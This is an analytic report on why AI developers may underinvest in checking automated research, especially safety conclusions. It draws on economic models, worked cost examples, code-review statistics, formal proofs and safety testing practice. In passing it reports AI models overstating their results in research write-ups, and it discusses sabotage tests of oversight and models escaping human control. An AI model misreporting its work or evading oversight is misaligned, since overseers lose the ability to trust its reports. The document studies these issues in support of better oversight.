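Several firms may be able to pay for the same check, because one developer trains a general model and other firms adapt it for hospitals, lawyers or travellers. In Tsoy's economic model, competition pushes travel agencies to spend more on chatbot safety, but their provider may spend too little because it does its safety work before it bargains over fees with each agency. The agencies do their own safety work after the bargaining.

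Suppose the provider could spend $30,000 on safety work that would save each of five agencies $10,000. The industry would gain $20,000. But if each agency keeps half of its saving when it bargains over fees, the provider earns only $25,000 more and doesn't do the work. The agencies would all be better off paying the provider a bit more, but each negotiates separately. A law that moved some of the agencies' existing liability to the provider wouldn't help in this model, because the provider would pass the cost on through higher fees.

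This model excludes catastrophic risk, so its favorable findings about competition don't apply to an AI system that helps someone attack a water company. Even for small errors, tougher competition can reduce total safety spending because it lowers the profits that safety work protects.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer and a specialist firm that adapts the developer's model. The developer invests in safety first, and the specialist adds to it. They share the revenue, which rises with both safety and performance. In the simplest example, each firm contributes 25 to the product's safety, for a total of 50 (safety is multiplied by 100 here for convenience).

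Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety level of at least 40. The product is already at 50, but the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 40 whatever the developer does. The developer therefore cuts its own contribution to zero, the specialist adds 40, and safety falls to 40. In this example, any minimum between 37.5 and 50 makes the product less safe. Lower minimums change nothing, and moderately higher ones improve safety. If the minimum is too high, the firms may give up on the product.

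Rules for both firms work better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 50 and the finished product must reach 100, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. Each firm wanted the other to invest more from the start but couldn't trust it to do so.

Tsoy does not find that weak rules backfire in this way. One likely reason is that Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, so it earns less if its AI model is less safe. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, the two firms negotiate how to split the revenue before either invests. The specialist has to make up for the provider's missing safety work at its own expense, and weak rules can still backfire.

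A law that required hospitals to test AI products but asked nothing of developers could lead developers to do fewer safety studies. A hospital could test the finished product on its own patients' records, but it couldn't easily replace a study of how the developer's training method affects honesty, because the hospital doesn't control the training.

### Three kinds of research error

These economic models lead to different predictions depending on whether an error lowers an AI model's measured performance, makes the AI model look safer than it is, or misleads other people who use the result.

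| Error in | Who loses | When it shows | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance results | Mostly the developer | Usually within days or months | The developer pays for most checks worth having |
| Safety conclusions | Mostly customers and the public | Perhaps years later, or never | Too few checks, especially of reassuring results |
| Results passed to others | Whoever builds on them | When someone tries to use them | Too few checks, unless users pay for quality or trace mistakes |

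**Performance results.** Suppose an AI system wrongly reports that a new training method improves a model's coding. The developer tries the method, tests the model and sees no improvement. Bowkis and colleagues note that research on capabilities usually has such fast feedback. The developer pays for the failed trial, so it has good reason to check expensive ideas before trying them. For cheap ideas, the best check may be to try them. If a trial costs $10,000 and a careful review of the report costs $20,000, a developer can reasonably skip the review.

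Developers have less reason to look for a mistake when it raises a test score. If test questions have leaked into the training data, for example, the developer sees an improvement. But customers may find out within weeks that the model is no better at their work, so this error still tends to show fairly soon.

Developers can't safely test a powerful model by giving it a real chance to cause a disaster. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results mean. In other fields, later work often exposes mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that a developer of advanced AI might release a dangerous model before a mistake in its safety research is found. In the economic model of Catalini, Hui and Wu, this long wait to discover mistakes makes checking expensive, and the developer has little reason to pay for it because it bears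 only a small share of the harm.

The developer also has more reason to check bad news than good news. Suppose 100 safety studies include 10 false alarms and 10 false reassurances. An alarm delays a release, so the developer rechecks every alarm and finds the 10 false ones. The reassuring studies cause no delay, so it doesn't recheck them. The 10 remaining mistakes all make the model look safer than it is, even if everyone involved is honest.

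More studies may not fix this. If three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.1% of the time. But if the same AI system designed all three, and there is a 5% chance that it misunderstands what the tests measure, all three will be wrong at least 5% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues warn that misjudging such shared errors can make an overall safety assessment badly wrong even if no single study is.

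A developer may publish a study, share a safety method with rivals or tell customers how well its model works. If the result is wrong, others waste money or rely on a safeguard that fails. Paying customers can push for better checks by negotiating lower fees, as in Tsoy's model, but readers of a free paper have no fee to negotiate. If the developer is racing a rival, it may even benefit when the rival wastes three months on a false result.

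Concern for its reputation gives a developer some reason to check its research, especially if it publishes enough for others to rerun the studies. People tend to discover a faulty method for improving performance when they use it, but a faulty safety method may spread to several developers before anyone notices, and the public would bear much of the harm.

### The same check on two studies

Suppose one AI-written report concludes that a new training method saves money, and another concludes that a new safeguard works. Each has a 10% chance of being wrong. A full check by experts costs $1 million and lowers that chance to 2%.

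If the performance report is wrong, the developer wastes $20 million and finds out almost at once. If the safety report is wrong, the safeguard fails after three years and causes $500 million in harm. There is a 20% chance that someone traces the harm to the developer, which would then lose $50 million. With future losses discounted at 10% a year, the check is worth the following amounts.

| | Performance report | Safety report |
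|---|---|---|
| Full check, worth to the developer | $1.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Full check, worth to society | $1.6 million | $30 million |
| Full check after an AI review, worth to the developer | $0.8 million | $0.3 million |
| Full check after an AI review, worth to society | $0.8 million | $15 million |

Without AI review, the developer pays for the full check on the performance report but not on the safety report, although the safety check is worth almost 20 times as much to society. The developer would pay for the safety check only if it expected to lose about $83 million from a traced failure, instead of $50 million.

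Suppose an AI reviewer costs $10,000 and lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 6%. The developer buys this review for both reports because it is worth far more than $10,000 for each. The full check can then lower the chance of an error by only 4 more percentage points, which halves its value. Skipping the full check on the performance report is now the right decision for society too. The full check on the safety report is still worth $15 million to society, but the developer has even less reason to pay for it.

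If the AI reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the report writer, it might lower the chance of an error only to 9% while the developer believes the chance is 6%. The full check on the performance report would then be worth $1.4 million, so skipping it would be a mistake. The developer would probably notice that the reviewer was missing errors after a few training methods failed, but it might go on trusting the reviewer with safety reports for years.

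## What AI developers have paid for so far

The models predict that a developer will pay for most worthwhile checks on its performance results, but for too few on its safety conclusions and on results that other people use. Testing this directly would require knowing what each check cost and how much harm it prevented, and developers rarely publish either figure. The record for 2025 and 2026 is therefore mainly indirect evidence, such as the share of code changes that a person read and the share of proofs that a computer can check.

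### Code changes

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that Google also says human developers review its AI-written code. This review could be anything from a quick glance to an hour of careful reading.

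*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer the AI or contribute to the work. This figure can't show whether Google DeepMind checks too little, because steering an AI system is different from checking its work. Someone who tells the system to try again after a failed test has steered it, perhaps without reading any of the code. Someone may also read one of the other 12% of changes closely and approve it as it stands.

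The record is much more detailed for the business software firm that told its engineers to double their output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 developers there and measured how the firm reviewed their changes.

| Share of code changes with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
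| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes grew 3.1-fold from early 2025 to April 2026, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 at the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The total amount of human checking also rose, since the number of changes with a written comment went from about 39 to about 65.

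The missing human reviews don't seem to have hurt the firm. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was about as likely to add a new feature in the same place as to fix a bug there. This fits the prediction for performance results, because a firm that soon notices its own bugs has good reason to keep the checks that prevent them. Either the missing human reviews would have caught little, or the automated reviews caught the same problems. The study can't rule out that the firm checks too little for problems that take longer to appear, such as a security flaw that nobody exploits for two years.

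The study doesn't report the total cost of review. After the first human review, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to be accepted than other changes of similar size by the same developers. Late in the study, the firm began accepting some changes after only an AI review.

AI reviewers don't seem to solve the problem of having too much code to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers, nearly all of whom had some experience using AI in reviews. The results don't support the idea that AI review removes the extra reviewing work created by AI-written code, although the interviews suggest this may be because developers with too much to review are the ones who turn to AI. AI review also takes up developers' time, since 89% said they check whether its comments on a change are valid.

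There are signs that reviewers are reading code less closely in AI research too. In the open-source AI projects that *Comprehension Audits* examined, human reviewers of AI-marked changes wrote 64% fewer comments per thousand lines by June 2026 than reviewers did in early 2024. For changes with no sign of AI use, the drop was 54%. This evidence is only suggestive, because AI-written code may need fewer comments per line and open-source projects differ from a developer's private code.

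The same paper reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning that it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. The person can do this without understanding the result. An OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Neither the figure nor the quotation shows that developers skipped a check worth paying for.

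### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics is the clearest case of developers paying for checks that outsiders can repeat, though they didn't always do so. In 2025, an OpenAI manager said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder reported that mathematicians and rivals criticized the claim because its wording suggested GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself, and that OpenAI researchers quickly backed away from it.

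In 2026, OpenAI provided much better evidence for its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People worked with an AI model to write up the ten results, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) takes this as the price of each solution and points out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the write-ups and the Lean proofs.

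A reader still has some work to do before trusting a Lean proof. Besides making sure that the formal statement is the right one, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists two things to look for:

- Extra assumptions. A file can assume something that it should prove, but a single command lists every assumption behind the main theorem.
- Gaps and shortcuts. Lean has a placeholder that stands in for a missing step, and some shortcuts rely on a larger body of software being correct.

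In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*, so roughly 9% of them led to a posted manuscript. About 45% of the manuscripts have computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so nearly 400 do not. If an expert needed 20 hours to check each of these, checking them all would take about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work, and mathematicians outside OpenAI would do most of it.

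OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. That is 0.4% of the total, but one day is too short to find every mistake. The quick correction does suggest that mistakes in this kind of work are found soon, which gives a developer a reason to avoid them.

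Other companies paid for formal proofs of theorems that mathematicians already accepted. In September, Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of agents took 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

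So developers do pay for checks on work they give away, which contradicts a simple prediction of underinvestment. But these checks are unusual because anyone can rerun them, and producing them is good advertising for an AI system. The manuscripts without proof code fit the prediction better, because OpenAI gets the publicity and others do much of the checking. Some of these manuscripts may also use mathematics that nobody has yet put into Lean, in which case proof code for them would have cost far more than for the others.

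### Safety research

Some safety research is almost as easy to check as a proof. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each failure had a measurable score, so checking a method mostly meant rerunning the test. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

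That comparison took up the time of scarce experts, so it is evidence against the claim that developers won't pay for human checks on safety research. But it is harder to find out whether a method that improves a score on a small model would make a much more capable model honest. Developers can't learn this by rerunning the experiment or by comparing the method with other people's ideas on the same small models.

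AI systems are still poor at the judgement this requires. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, random guessing would score at least 60% about 4% of the time, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) and found two newer models near chance and one below it.

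TASTE helps explain why checking safety research remains expensive, though it doesn't measure what developers spend. Even people matched its labels only 77% of the time. If three experts made independent errors at that rate, a majority vote would be right about 87% of the time but cost three times as much as one expert.

Experts are particularly useful when an AI system exaggerates. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

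Epoch AI, an outside research group, paid for this test, so it doesn't show whether developers would have caught the exaggeration. The test also can't be reused for long, because once a model has been trained on text that describes the human method, somebody has to find a new method for the next test.

Google's assessment of its own research is another safety conclusion that needs checking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and finds that people remain involved even where parts of it are being automated. This is reassuring, since faster research would leave less time for precautions. The next month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google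 DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. AI might speed up some steps while others hold back the whole process, or its contribution might have grown since the report's data were collected. An outside check would help settle the question. When METR examined Anthropic from the inside, it estimated a bigger speed-up than the company had published. Google's report has headings for independent outside testing under weapons, hacking and manipulation, but none under its assessment of AI research. The missing heading only weakly supports the prediction that reassuring results get fewer checks, because an outsider could have examined the assessment without the report giving that work its own heading.

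### Money, testing time and rivals

No leading developer appears to publish what it spends on checking automated research. The best-known promise about safety spending came in 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team doing this research, which OpenAI had by then dissolved, had never received that much. If the report is right, OpenAI provided less computing power than it had judged necessary, which fits underinvestment. But the pledge was for doing safety research, and only some of the computing power would have gone to checking that research.

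The evidence on testing time also comes mainly from the press. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be true for known problems, where the same tests can be rerun, but a two-month search for unknown problems is hard to compress into a week. Of the evidence on developers' spending, this fits the race models best, though it relies on unnamed sources and OpenAI's explanation could account for part of the cut.

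Outside assessors had more time by late 2026, when OpenAI gave Transluce six weeks and Apollo Research four months. Both assessments were reviews inside the company rather than tests before a particular release, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI reversed the earlier cut.

Developers have also published more. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the report came out weeks after the model and that one AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, published 18 months later, is more than 90 pages long. We can't tell from a report's timing or length how much checking Google paid for, because tests done on time can be reported late and a long report can describe tests done badly.

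The developers' own policies give firmer evidence about competition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* said in 2025 that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause that year, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little risk if a rival were already creating the same risk.

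That reasoning depends on the kind of risk. If attackers need only one unguarded model, a second adds little risk. But if each unguarded model has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster by escaping human control, a second raises the total from 10% to 19%, adding almost as much risk as the first.

These clauses show that developers expect pressure from rivals, as developers do in the race models, but not that anyone has used the clauses to drop a check. The clauses might even help keep standards up if developers can see one another's safeguards, as the threat of a renewed race does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But they mostly concern safeguards on powerful models rather than reruns of the research behind those models.

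### Other explanations for missing checks

A developer may skip a check because nobody knows how to do it well. One example is the comprehension audit. An auditor picks a piece of research and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI, in a meeting that might last 90 minutes. If they can't explain an important part, the developer has to pause any release that depends on the work until they can.

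A few audits would be enough to detect a widespread problem. If staff don't understand a quarter of their projects, the chance that audits of 17 randomly chosen projects all miss the problem is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%. According to *Comprehension Audits*, no known published safety regime required such evidence in October 2026. But the idea was new, nobody had tried it at a leading developer, and the grading rules were untested, so it's too early to blame developers for not paying for these audits.

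The incentives may still become a problem once the method works. Each audit takes only ninety minutes of a few researchers' time, but a developer that failed a quarter of its 17 audits would face about four pauses. The developers whose audits would reveal the most problems therefore have the most to lose by agreeing to them. The paper's answer is that a developer's leaders also want to keep track of their own research.

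Immature methods are a weaker excuse for skipping older checks, since researchers already know how to rerun an experiment with fresh data or have a second person read the code. For these checks, a more plausible explanation is that developers do more than they publish. They have good reasons for secrecy, because a detailed account of a check can reveal the method under study. But unpublished evidence doesn't always favor the developer. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of its public risk report, and those examples made the company's monitoring look weaker.

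Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures that could help distinguish between these explanations. One is to tell an AI system to sabotage research and see whether the developer's usual oversight catches it. Another is to go back over known defects and record who had reviewed the work and how long each defect took to find. *Comprehension Audits* objects that the first measure mainly tests automated oversight rather than whether people understand the research, and that the second shows a problem only after it has happened.

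A simpler version could test the prediction about safety research directly. A developer could plant 50 errors in reports on performance and 50 in reports on safety, without telling the reviewers, and record how many errors the reviewers caught and how long they spent on each report. If they spent ten hours on each performance report and two on each safety report, that would fit underinvestment. If they spent ten hours on every report and still missed more of the safety errors, the problem would probably be the checks. The developer could publish the hours and catch rates without revealing anything about its training methods.
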